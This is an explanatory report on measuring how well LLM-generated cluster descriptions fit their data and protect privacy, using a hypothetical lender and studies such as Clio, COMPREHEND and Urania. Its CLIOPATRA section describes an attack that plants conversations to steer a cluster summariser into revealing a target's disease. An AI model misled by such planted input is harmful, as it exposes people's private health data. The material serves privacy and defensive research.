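A high cosine similarity between the description's embedding and the cluster's centroid is weak evidence that the description fits the cluster. Software can calculate this similarity with almost no compute and without the judging step.

A cluster's centroid is the average of its members' embeddings, and it can be unlike any of them. Suppose half of the applications in a cluster are for a car and have the embedding (1, 0), and the other half are for a kitchen and have the embedding (0, 1), so the centroid is (0.5, 0.5). A description with the embedding (1, 1), perhaps "applicants who want a car and a kitchen", has a cosine similarity of 1 to the centroid. But the description is false of every member, and its similarity to each is only 0.71.

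Embeddings also capture topic better than truth. "Applicants who sent bank statements" and "applicants who failed to send bank statements" share most of their words and would probably lie close together. Embeddings represent numbers even less well, since the models that Deng and colleagues tested barely distinguished a 20% stake from a 5% one. If the same embedding model formed the clusters, its weaknesses affect both the cluster and the description being compared with it.

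The similarity has no natural pass mark either, because typical values vary between embedding models. Murray and colleagues avoid needing one by requiring only that a name be closer to its own cluster than to any other. This test can catch a name attached to the wrong cluster, but not one that is merely too broad or partly false.

Distance is better suited to questions about the records. In *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?*, Chiang, Laban and Gunes (2025) clustered questions that people had asked therapists online, then used distance to check whether students' disclosures to a supportive robot fitted any of those clusters. About 91% did. This result depends on where the disclosures lie in the embedding space, so it would be the same even if every cluster had the wrong name.

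### COMPREHEND

The most detailed measurements of descriptions come from work on the prompts people send to language models. Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *COMPREHEND* that existing methods give clusters names too general to be useful. They propose a different way to build descriptions and a way to score them.

One text entails another if everything in the second follows from the first. "A self-employed baker who sent six bank statements" entails "a self-employed applicant who sent bank statements", but not the other way round. A description is faithful to a cluster if every member entails it.

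COMPREHEND starts from single prompts and works upwards:

1. A language model writes one sentence stating each prompt's main task. The similarity of two prompts is the cosine similarity of their full texts plus that of their main tasks, so long pasted material doesn't drown out the actual request.
2. A matching algorithm pairs up all the prompts so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It doesn't simply join the closest pair first. If A and B have a similarity of 0.9 but this leaves C with D at 0.1, the total is 1.0. Pairing A with C and B with D at 0.8 each gives 1.6, so the algorithm chooses that.
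3. A language model writes a description of what the two prompts in a pair have in common. If another model finds that either prompt supports less than 40% of it, the first model tries again, up to twice.
4. Optionally, the software looks at three close neighbours of a prompt and attaches any that support more than 70% of the description. A prompt left over from an odd number joins the description it supports best.
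5. The descriptions become the next level's texts, and the process repeats until one is left.

With 256 prompts, pairing alone gives 128 descriptions on the first level, then 64, and so on, for a total of 255.

The third step is hard because the description should cover only what the two texts share. If a baker applies for a car loan and a plumber applies for a kitchen loan, and both sent bank statements, the description should be "self-employed applicants who sent bank statements". A description that also included both the car and the kitchen would be false of each application. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that models still sometimes combine the two texts or summarise only one. Their instructions also forbid the model to decline, so it describes even unrelated pairs.

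#### How the scoring works

For each description, a language model judge receives two prompts drawn at random from the group it describes. The judge scores each prompt by the share of the description's details that the prompt supports. Average entailment is the mean of the two scores. Minimum entailment is the lower score, which exposes a description based on only one of the prompts. The judge deducts for details the description adds, but not for details it leaves out.

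A separate score, informativeness, is the share of a prompt's important information that the description keeps. Specificity is the average entailment for the cluster's members minus the entailment for a very similar prompt from outside the cluster.

Suppose a description contains four details. Of two applications drawn from its cluster, one supports all four details and the other supports two, so average entailment is 75% and minimum entailment is 50%. If a similar application from outside the cluster also supports two, its entailment is 50%, and specificity is the 25-point difference between that and the cluster's average.

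The comparison was with EvalTree, an earlier method that repeatedly splits prompts with k-means and gives each group a short phrase naming the ability involved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the descriptions for both methods, and GPT-5.4 Mini judged them. These are the results for 256 prompts from WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users:

| Measure | EvalTree | EvalTree with longer descriptions | COMPREHEND |
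|---|---|---|---|
| Average entailment | 36.3% | 29.9% | 55.9% |
| Minimum entailment | 22.6% | 17.6% | 41.7% |
| Average informativeness | 22.9% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| Specificity (points) | 13.0 | 17.3 | 32.5 |
| Words per description | 5.7 | 19.4 | 21.6 |

The middle column matters most for anyone considering asking for more detail to fix vague names. Longer descriptions were nearly twice as informative, but entailment fell, meaning more of their content was untrue of a typical member. COMPREHEND's descriptions were about as long and much more faithful.

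Most of that gain came from changing the instructions and the source text. When Balakrishnan and colleagues kept EvalTree's k-means groups but used their own instructions and the original prompts, average entailment rose from 36.3% to 50.4%. Pairing the prompts raised it to 53.5%, and the remaining steps added about two points. A lender could therefore probably get much of the benefit by changing its labelling prompt, without rebuilding its clusters.

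COMPREHEND's advantage over EvalTree held on a second dataset, UltraFeedback, where average entailment was 55.3% for COMPREHEND and 36.2% for EvalTree. It also held when two other models wrote the descriptions, though the gap varied from about 9 to 22 points.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help a reader predict results. GPT-5.4 Mini received 63 descriptions of groups of prompts, with an older model's average score on each group, and wrote a report of about 1,000 words. The researchers then measured how well the report predicted the older model's scores on the 64 individual prompts. For Llama-2 7B, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.45 with COMPREHEND and 0.36 with EvalTree. For Gemma 7B, the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.20 and 0.19. With so few prompts, neither comparison is strong evidence, but the test would suit a lender.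 If staff who know only the descriptions and decline rates can't predict which applications the pipeline declines, the descriptions don't explain much about its decisions.

#### The human check

At least three crowdworkers scored each of 30 descriptions from COMPREHEND. On average, they found that a cluster's members supported 66.4% of its description and that the nearest non-members supported 58.9%. This gap of only 7.5 points could be partly or wholly due to chance, since each average has a standard error of about 3 points.

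This gap is much smaller than the 32.5 points in the main results. Strict human judging doesn't seem to be the reason, because the model judge gave 65.7% and 59.8% in the same comparison. The choice of texts is a more likely explanation. Whatever the reason, a close outsider fitted these 30 descriptions almost as well as a member did, which leads to low precision.

The workers also agreed little with one another, with a correlation of 0.12 between two workers' entailment scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The model judge had a correlation of 0.29 with a single worker and 0.43 with the workers' average. Balakrishnan and colleagues take this as support for the judge. It is some support, but scores on which people barely agree can't validate the judge very precisely. The team also used an AI tool to identify low-quality workers, which may have removed some genuine disagreement.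 After they set aside a further group of borderline responses, the correlation between workers on entailment rose to 0.31, while the judge's correlation with the workers' average fell to 0.31.

### How 99% and 36% can both be right

Clio's reviewers accepted 99% of titles for random conversations, and EvalTree's average entailment was 36%. These results are compatible because Clio's reviewers decided whether a title fitted a group as a whole, while EvalTree's model judge estimated how much of a description a randomly drawn member supported.

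Each detail in a description can be true of most members of a cluster even when few members fit the whole description. Suppose a lender's language model describes a cluster of loan applicants as "self-employed applicants with irregular income who want to buy a vehicle", and each of the three details is true of 60% of the members. A reviewer finds that most members share each detail and accepts the description. The average member fits 60% of the details. But if the details are statistically independent, the description's recall, meaning the share of members who fit all three, is only 0.6³, or about 22%.

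The two tests also differed in difficulty. Clio's clusters came from large collections of conversations, in which close matches are common. EvalTree organised 256 varied prompts into a full hierarchy, and its average includes descriptions near the top that cover dozens of unrelated requests. A description can also pass a yes/no test despite small faults that would lower a percentage score.

The reviewers' question is the relevant one for a list that staff browse to see what the pipeline handles. If staff plan to treat each person in a cluster as the description implies, they need the entailment figure. Neither figure measures how many people outside the cluster also fit the description.

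### Who did the judging

In each of these studies, the people who built the system or recommended the method also tested it. In several, language models did much of the judging.

| Test | Who wrote the descriptions | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Clio's titles | Claude | Tamkin and colleagues |
| Clio's known topics | Claude | Claude, using categories the researchers had chosen |
| Labels for unseen texts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A language model, apparently the same one |
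| Labels for scientific papers | A GPT-4 model | Murray and colleagues |
| COMPREHEND | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini, with a small check by crowdworkers |

A model judge can make the same mistakes as the writer. If the writer attributes the 40 misread incomes to applicants exaggerating, a judge with similar training may well agree every time. Suppose 10% of a lender's descriptions contain a serious error. If the judge misses a fifth of these errors, 2% of all descriptions pass with a serious error. If it misses four-fifths because it shares the writer's mistakes, 8% do, and the descriptions still receive an excellent score.

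Balakrishnan and colleagues use a writer model and a judge model from different companies. A third model, GPT-4o Mini, does the scoring while COMPREHEND builds its descriptions, so the method can't adapt to the final judge. The lender should do the same, but a different model won't help if it reads the same faulty summaries as the writer, so the judge needs the original records.

A lender can measure the judge's mistakes by having people label some of the same records. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the applications that really fit a description and wrongly accepts 2% of those that don't. For the lender's cluster, it would accept about 857 members and 4,770 outsiders, giving an apparent precision of 15% instead of 23%. The correction is

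true share = (accepted share − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

The judge accepts 4.82% of items outside the cluster, so the true share is (4.82 − 2) / (95 − 2), or 3.03%, which recovers the 3,000. The correction is only as accurate as the human labels it relies on. When matches are rare, a small error in the false acceptance rate changes the result a lot.

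### A test routine

A team at the lender could combine the useful parts of these tests as follows:

1. **Split the description into details.** "Self-employed applicants who documented income with bank statements" becomes two yes/no questions. Save their wording.
2. **Draw the records.** Take 50 members that the labelling model didn't receive, 50 of the nearest outsiders, and 2,000 applications at random from the other clusters. Mix them and remove the cluster numbers.
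3. **Judge each record.** Have a model from a different company answer the questions from the original documents. Two people then label the same 100 records, half of them ones that the model accepted, without seeing its answers.
4. **Calculate the measures.** Use the members for recall and faithfulness, and compare them with the nearest outsiders for specificity. For precision, scale up the members and random outsiders that fit to the full numbers of each.
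5. **Run the controls.** Repeat the process for several random groups. Also test each cluster against the description of its nearest neighbour, which should fit clearly worse than its own.
6. **Record the result.** Store the scores with the description, and test again whenever the wording or the cluster's membership changes noticeably.

If 45 of the 50 members fit, recall is 90%, give or take about 8 points. If 61 of the 2,000 random outsiders fit, precision is about 23%, with a range of roughly 19% to 29% from sampling error in the outsiders alone. That whole range is below 50%, so the lender can be told that most people who fit the description are outside the cluster.

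One random set of outsiders can serve all 100 clusters, apart from the few records that belong to the cluster being tested. The model would still make about 210,000 judgements. At the price Yang and colleagues estimated for labelling online comments, this would cost about $60, or more if the applications are long. Human time is scarcer. At a minute per record, two people labelling 100 records each would together spend over three hours on every cluster, so it makes sense to reserve human labelling for the clusters that staff intend to act on.

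How well a description must score depends on its use. For browsing, it may be enough that the description matches 80% of the cluster and clearly fewer of the nearest cases outside it. If staff want to make a claim about everyone who fits a description, they should measure the decline rate for those people directly, regardless of the description's precision. A description used as a live rule needs stricter testing because it will apply to cases that didn't exist when the team tested it.

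None of these steps would reveal a problem that the description leaves out. To test for such omissions, the team can plant a known problem, much as Tamkin and colleagues planted known topics. It copies 40 ordinary applications into a test dataset, divides each extracted income by ten, and runs the clustering and labelling again. If no description or list of exceptions mentions the mismatch, the team repeats the test with 80 copies, then 160. The smallest number of copies at which the descriptions reliably mention the mismatch is a rough estimate of how many applications a similar fault would have to affect before readers would notice it.

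## Personal data in cluster descriptions

A description that reliably reports a fault affecting 40 loan applicants also contains information about those people. A reader who can identify them learns part of what is in their loan files, even if the description names nobody.

### How a summary of many records can reveal one person

A cluster description leaks personal data most obviously when it copies a detail such as an applicant's name or employer. A description without such details can still identify people if it fits very few of them. For example, "Veterinary practice owners in a small town who applied after a bankruptcy" might fit only two people, both of whom their neighbours could name.

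The figures beside a description can reveal personal information too. If a dashboard shows a 100% decline rate for a cluster, a reader who knows that a colleague's application is in that cluster can infer that the lender declined the colleague. Leaving out small counts doesn't always prevent such inferences. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium. If "high" is the only other category, a reader can infer that the remaining conversation showed high frustration, even if that count is omitted.

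Small clusters carry the most risk. When the lender samples 50 applications from a cluster of 1,000, each applicant has a 5% chance of being in the prompt. In a cluster of 20, every application is in the prompt, and a detail shared by three business partners applies to 15% of the members. A reader who knows that someone is in the cluster also has only 20 candidates to consider. Anthropic holds that the acceptable number of candidates depends on the subject, because narrowing a cluster to 20 people who like swimming does less harm than narrowing it to 20 who want to end a relationship.

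### Clio's four privacy layers

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly. It includes anything that could identify a small group or organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. Clio has four layers of protection:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
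3. The model that describes each cluster has instructions to leave out private information.
4. Another model, the auditor, reads the descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

To measure the effect, Tamkin and colleagues had the auditor rate text from 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 (identifies an individual or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). A rating of 3 means that the text might narrow the candidates to a few thousand people, which they considered acceptable.

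| Text | Share with an unacceptable rating (1 or 2) |
|---|---|
| Raw conversations | About 10% |
| Summaries of single conversations | About 1.5% |
| Cluster descriptions | None |

The auditor, a language model, gave almost all the cluster descriptions a 5 and the rest a 4. This is a good result, but it depends on the auditor's accuracy, which was 98% on a test set of 1,237 examples. The researchers made the private examples in that set by inserting invented details, such as names and addresses, into harmless descriptions. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether the auditor can catch details that look harmless but together identify someone.

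When leaks are rare, an error rate of 2% can also produce more false flags than there are leaks. If the auditor wrongly flagged 2% of 5,000 harmless summaries, it would flag 100, while a rate of 1.5% amounts to only 75. If the 5,000 conversations formed 100 clusters, there would be only 100 descriptions to check, and finding none unacceptable would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

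Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the layers could fail together, for example if the auditor made the same mistakes as the summarising model. They offer no formal guarantee because they think one is difficult to give for free-form text.

### CanaryBench

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested how often cluster summaries repeat identifying text word for word. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted "canaries" (invented email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses and unique phrases) in about 60% of them. Software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and summarised each one by quoting typical conversations. Mehta counted a leak whenever a canary appeared unchanged in its cluster's summary.

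Summaries leaked at least one canary from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them (96%). But only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries leaked (2.8%), so any one person's chance of exposure was small.

Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used software to remove text that looked like email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers. No canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

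Mehta didn't test the two defences separately, but removing the identifiers probably mattered more. The 32 published clusters still contained 1,699 canaries, 93% of the original number. If the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of them had leaked before, so removing the identifiers must have stopped those leaks. The canaries were fairly easy to remove because the software had patterns for them. Mehta notes that it would miss a phrase like "the developer from Palo Alto who posted about their startup".

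No language model wrote these summaries, so the 96% figure doesn't apply to systems like Clio. It is more relevant to a dashboard that prints example records beside each description. A lender that prints such records should probably assume they will contain identifiers unless it removes them.

### CLIOPATRA

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a more serious threat, in which someone deliberately tries to extract one person's information. The attacker is an outsider who can open accounts with the AI assistant and read the published cluster descriptions. The attacker knows which models the system uses, its minimum cluster size, and the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which of 47 diseases the target has.

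The attacker submits conversations designed to be grouped into the target's cluster and influence its description. A minimum cluster size offers little protection because the planted conversations count towards it.

Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 real conversations from the public WildChat dataset and 100 invented medical conversations as targets. A language model that guessed the disease from the known facts alone was right 22% of the time. The table gives the attack's results for four families of models.

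| Models running Clio | Correct, using text search | Correct, using a language model to read the descriptions | Targets whose disease the search found in a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% |

In the text search, the attacker guesses whenever the descriptions don't help. For Claude, half of the 34 correct answers were such guesses. The last column counts only the diseases the attacker named without guessing. These were correct every time for Gemma, Llama and Claude and 98% of the time for Qwen, so the attacker knows when an answer is reliable.

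The attack became much weaker as the dataset grew. With Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms found the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure represents only two targets, but both counted as real leaks under the test's standard.

Across the four families, the attack found the disease in 163 cluster descriptions, and the auditor rated none of them unacceptable. It gave more than half of them the top score, on the grounds that ages and symptoms are common and that the text included no names. A lender with a similar auditor could instead prompt it to assess whether someone who knows an applicant's age, job and town would recognise that person.

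All the targets were invented, so it is unclear how often the attack would succeed against real users. Kairouz also helped develop Urania, a rival approach with a formal guarantee.

### Anthropic's response

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic. They write that the company acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio.

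In August 2026, Anthropic announced that three outside research groups had used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received only aggregate results, which Anthropic also published. Before publication, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the cluster descriptions and failed. The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

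Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know the study's question or dates in advance and the conversations would have to get through random sampling and a human review of every description. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the details early, and that malicious users already run large numbers of automated accounts.

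Anthropic's argument seems reasonable for a random sample of very heavy traffic, but it relies partly on keeping the study's timing secret. The Imperial audit doesn't settle the matter, since the team worked from finished clusters and couldn't plant anything in them.

Planting records would usually be harder at a lender, which checks applicants' identities, than on a platform where anyone can post. For the lender, the more likely threat is an employee who recognises an acquaintance in a description.

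### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a system publishes. Take two datasets, x and x′, that differ by one record. A randomised method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the stronger the protection. If δ is negligible, adding one person's record can make any output at most 4% more likely when ε is 0.04, but up to 148 times as likely when ε is 5.

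Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system like Clio that meets this definition:

1. It groups the conversations with a version of k-means that adds random noise when it computes the centroids.
2. It adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that then fall below a minimum.
3. For a sample of each cluster's conversations, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list.
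4. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
5. A language model writes the description from those keywords alone.

The model that writes the description never receives a record, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on whether it follows instructions. However, this protection reduces detail. Liu and colleagues found that 72% of the topics in a non-private system's descriptions also appeared in Urania's at their loosest setting, with a total ε of about 17. At the strictest, with an ε of about 5, the share was 8%, and the number of clusters had fallen from about 3,700 to 300. A language model still chose Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but it compared descriptions of individual conversations, so this test wouldn't have detected missing topics.

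Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With Claude models and an ε of 25, the diseases it extracted were correct 48% of the time, compared with 100% for Clio. With an ε of 50, they were correct 65% of the time. Both ε values are too high to guarantee much privacy, and the researchers didn't test lower ones.

Much stricter privacy settings are possible with enough data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM...* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini at a total ε of at most 0.04. It reported on roughly 800 clusters and excluded any with fewer than 50 conversations.

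Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for someone who has many. A lender using the same kind of guarantee would have to treat all of an applicant's records as one to give the applicant its full protection.

### What the protections hide

These protections all make small groups harder to see, and an inspector may be looking for those groups. If the 40 applicants with misread bank statements formed their own cluster, a minimum size of 50 would remove it. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to publish, which keeps their records in the results but can put unrelated activities under one description.

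Noise has a similar effect. If the lender publishes a count with an ε of 0.04, using the standard method for a single count, the typical error is about 35. That hardly changes the decline rate of the cluster of 1,000, where 620 declines might become 585 or 655. But a count of 38 declines among the 40 misread applications could easily become 3 or 73. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer differentially private method, says earlier work mostly counts one attribute at a time, but a lender needs to count declines and document language together to find this fault.

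Vague wording can also hide unfair treatment. A description such as "Applicants with unusual documents" protects people who bank in a particular country, but it conceals that the pipeline may be failing them because of where they bank. Clio doesn't support analysis by geography, which protects users but would prevent a lender from checking whether its pipeline treats one region worse than another.

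Privacy rules also make descriptions harder to test. Anthropic found that a poorly worded question could lead to misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. It had the outside researchers first try their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

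For Anthropic's safety investigations, which have uncovered coordinated abuse, Tamkin and colleagues drop the minimum cluster sizes and the auditor, and they let authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of people can view those results.

A lender could do the same by giving a small audit team the unfiltered clusters and the original records, and giving everyone else a version with minimum cluster sizes and more general wording. The second version could still include one line summarizing everything it withholds, such as "37 clusters of fewer than 50 people, 1,110 applications, 48% declined". Compared with an overall decline rate of about 30%, that figure would give other staff a reason to ask the audit team about the small clusters.

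## Reading cluster descriptions on a dashboard

The lender's audit team can open the original records, but nobody can read 100,000 of them a month. A good dashboard lets an inspector start with all the applications, find the clusters that look unusual, and narrow the search to a few records that show whether something is wrong. The inspector uses the cluster descriptions to decide where to look, so the figures and links around them affect what the inspector concludes.

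### From overview to a single application

Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio's interface for analysts who don't know in advance what they are looking for. They cite a rule from data visualisation research: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand". A map places similar conversations near one another, and a tree sorts the clusters into broad and narrow categories. Analysts can colour the map by a measured value, such as growth or the share of conversations in Spanish. When they select a cluster, a sidebar breaks it down by other facets and over time. Staff with permission can also open example conversations.

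Suppose the lender has a similar dashboard, whose tree has four top categories of 25,000 applications each, and an inspector colours the tree by decline rate. One category contains the cluster of 1,000 applications with a 62% decline rate. If the lender declined 30% of the other 24,000 applications in that category, the category's rate is only 31.3%, and on most colour scales it would look the same as the other three. The lender can avoid this by marking each category with the highest decline rate among its clusters as well as the average.

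The inspector opens the category and selects the cluster. A chart shows that its decline rate has been close to 62% for three months, so the rate probably isn't a one-month accident. Broken down by document language, the rate is 95% for the 40 applicants with foreign-language statements and 61% for everyone else. In the first few of those 40 records, the applicant's stated income is 3,200 and the extracted income is 320.

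That is enough to start investigating whether the document reader misplaces the decimal point in foreign statements. The 61% among everyone else needs a separate investigation.

This search was easy because the lender had stored each document's language. Without that field, the inspector would have to rely on chance or on the exceptions listed with the description.

### How Clio builds its tree

Clio can produce thousands of clusters, too many for a flat list. Tamkin and colleagues group them into categories with a mixture of k-means and language-model calls. They also tried HDBSCAN and other standard methods for building hierarchies, but found the results worse. Each new level of the tree takes six steps:

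1. **Embed.** An embedding model turns each cluster's name and description into a list of numbers.
2. **Form neighbourhoods.** K-means groups these embeddings into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, because the full list might not fit into one prompt.
3. **Propose parents.** For each neighbourhood, Claude suggests broader categories. The prompt also includes the nearest clusters outside the neighbourhood, so that those on a boundary count neither twice nor not at all.
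4. **Remove duplicates.** Claude merges and refines the suggestions from all the neighbourhoods.
5. **Assign.** Claude places each cluster under the category that fits it best. The software shuffles the list of categories each time, so that their order doesn't favour any of them.
6. **Rename.** Claude writes a new name and description for each category from the clusters that ended up in it.

The process repeats until the top level is small enough to browse. The target size of each level follows from

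n(l) / n(l − 1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1 / (L − 1))

where n(l) is the number of clusters at level l and L is the number of levels. If the lender wants three levels, with 100 clusters at the bottom and four categories at the top, the ratio is (4/100)^(1/2), or 0.2. The middle level would have about 20 categories.

Claude builds the higher levels from names and descriptions alone, without going back to the conversations. Anything a cluster's description leaves out is therefore missing from the levels above it. If the document reader's fault affects some people in each of three clusters, covering self-employed applicants, seasonal workers and pensioners, and no description mentions it, the clusters will probably end up in different branches. An overlay of document language across the whole tree would still connect them.

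Names also become vaguer towards the top of the hierarchy. In Clio's analysis of the public WildChat conversations, a request to reduce memory use when training a language model and a question about what is "metaphysically real" both ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Reviewers accepted nearly all of Clio's higher-level titles, but such broad titles are hard to call wrong. An inspector who skips a branch because its name sounds dull could miss clusters on almost any subject.

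### Why distances on the map mislead

Clio's embeddings have 768 dimensions and its map has two, so the map can't preserve all the distances. For example, four clusters can be equally far apart in the embedding space, but only three can be equally far apart on a flat map. The layout of four clusters with the smallest mismatch is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. The mismatch gets worse with more clusters.

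Clio draws its map with UMAP, using each conversation's 15 nearest neighbours. Close neighbours therefore tend to stay together, but the gaps between distant groups are much less meaningful. The settings also let similar points pack tightly, which can make a gradual range of cases look like separate groups. These distortions don't affect Clio's published results, because Tamkin and colleagues use the map only for browsing.

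Datadog similarly warns in its documentation for another clustering feature, the *Trace Cluster Map*, that the map's scatter plot can misrepresent the distance between records. Users can switch to a layout that packs each cluster's records together.

Two neighbouring clusters on the lender's dashboard may not contain similar people, so an inspector who sees decline rates of 62% and 30% could wrongly conclude that the pipeline treats similar people differently. The dashboard should list each cluster's nearest neighbours as measured in the original embeddings, and the inspector should use that list for any comparison.

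### What Anthropic found with Clio

The best evidence that this kind of inspection finds real problems comes from Anthropic's safety work in 2024. One large cluster contained requests from many different accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. Other clusters led staff to the network of accounts that sent an identical roleplay prompt, and to accounts reselling access to Claude. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Clio grouped several of these attempts by meaning even though their format varied enough to evade simple text matching.

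In each case, staff used the cluster only to decide where to look. Authorised reviewers read conversations before taking action, and Anthropic didn't ban anyone based on a cluster alone. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, so a lender can't use these cases to estimate how much of an inspector's time would go to false leads.

A lender could look for the same pattern. Sixty applications with different names but nearly identical employer letters might each pass when checked individually. It would help to show the number of separate applicants, brokers and devices beside each cluster's size.

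Anthropic also used Clio when it expected problems but couldn't predict what they would be. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. Before the US elections that year, a smaller model judged whether each conversation related to US politics, and Clio clustered the ones that did. Most clusters that Tamkin and colleagues name were ordinary, such as explanations of the political system. Others led Anthropic to do further runs and some manual review, and to remove accounts, mostly for producing general campaign material.

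Narrowing the data before clustering makes small problems easier to find. The lender's 40 misread applications are 0.04% of a month's total. If the lender had just introduced a new document reader for 2,000 applications and clustered only those, the 40 misread applications would be 2% of the total.

### Comparing two scores in every cluster

Anthropic's classifiers flag conversations that may be harmful. To find out where the classifiers go wrong, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 500,000 conversations from two weeks in late 2024 on a scale from 1 (not concerning) to 5 (extremely concerning). They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly.

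The clusters where the two disagreed were more useful than the correlation. The classifiers flagged many harmless requests for help with CVs, possibly because these contain so much personal information. They also flagged questions about security programming, conversations about choosing profile pictures, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content.

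This method has two weaknesses. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct because they had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of 200 conversations. If Claude and the classifiers make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. A correlation also doesn't detect consistent bias. If one system flags 20%, 40% and 60% of three clusters and the other flags 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is 1, even though the first flags twice as many.

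The lender can use a better second opinion, because people can review applications that the pipeline has already decided. Say they review 100 random applications from each of four clusters, with these results:

| Cluster | Pipeline declined | Reviewers declined | Only the pipeline declined | Only the reviewers declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, bank statements | 62 | 40 | 26 | 4 |
| Salaried, payslips | 30 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
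| Recent movers | 30 | 30 | 14 | 14 |
| Recent graduates | 15 | 28 | 2 | 15 |

The pipeline seems too strict with the self-employed applicants and too lenient with the graduates. The problem with the recent movers is easier to miss, because the pipeline and the reviewers declined them at the same rate but disagreed about 28 of the 100 people. A comparison of averages, like the one in Clio, can't show these disagreements, so the dashboard also needs the last two columns.

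Reviewers should work from the original documents without knowing the pipeline's decision. Otherwise they may repeat the document reader's mistakes or just agree with the decision. Two people should also review some of the same applications. If they disagree with each other on about 15 in 100, then 28 disagreements with the pipeline are less alarming than they seem.

In a sample of 100 applications, the gap for the self-employed cluster is 22 percentage points, give or take about 10. The rates would not reveal the misread statements, because the cluster's decline rate would fall by only 2.6 points if correcting the incomes turned 26 declines into approvals. But the sample should contain about four misread applications, so reviewers who write down a reason for every disagreement would probably notice the fault.

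The main obstacle is time. At ten minutes per application, reviewing 100 applications from every cluster would take nearly 1,700 hours. Limiting the review to ten clusters would reduce that to about 170. The lender could choose five clusters for their unusual rates and five at random, because clusters like the recent movers would never be chosen for their rates.

### Datadog Patterns

Datadog's Patterns, as documented in 2026, is close to a ready-made version of this dashboard, though Datadog built it for applications based on language models. It can run daily, weekly or on demand, and each run takes five to ten minutes. The main page shows the number of interactions analysed, the number of topics, and the share of interactions in a named topic rather than the Outliers group.

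Each topic has a generated name and description, with these figures beside it:

- the number of interactions and their share of the total
- estimated cost and token use
- the number and rate of errors
- median latency, meaning the typical response time
- results from any automatic evaluations the customer has set up

A bubble chart plots each topic's volume against one of these measures, so it is easy to spot a topic with many errors for its size. Users can open a topic, read its inputs and outputs, and open the full log of any request. They can also send selected interactions to a queue for human review, which is roughly what the lender would need for the comparison above.

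The documented fields don't include how many interactions the labelling model received, how well the description fits the interactions in the topic, or how many interactions outside the topic it also fits. Users therefore see exact error figures next to a fluent description with no measure of its accuracy. A language model also assigns each interaction to its topic, so the counts may depend partly on how the topics are worded.

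Users can compare a run with an earlier one, and Patterns marks some topics as new. Datadog suggests that a new topic near the top of the list signals a new use case or a new kind of failure. That is reasonable for a large topic, but the cap on sample size can make a small topic look new when it isn't. Suppose that every month 100 of the lender's 100,000 applications are of one kind, the tool samples 10,000, and a topic needs at least ten members to appear. The sample would contain ten of them on average, and at least ten about 55% of the time. For any two months, there is a 25% chance that the topic would be absent from the earlier run and present in the later one, even though the number of such applications hadn't changed.

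### Summaries that cite their evidence

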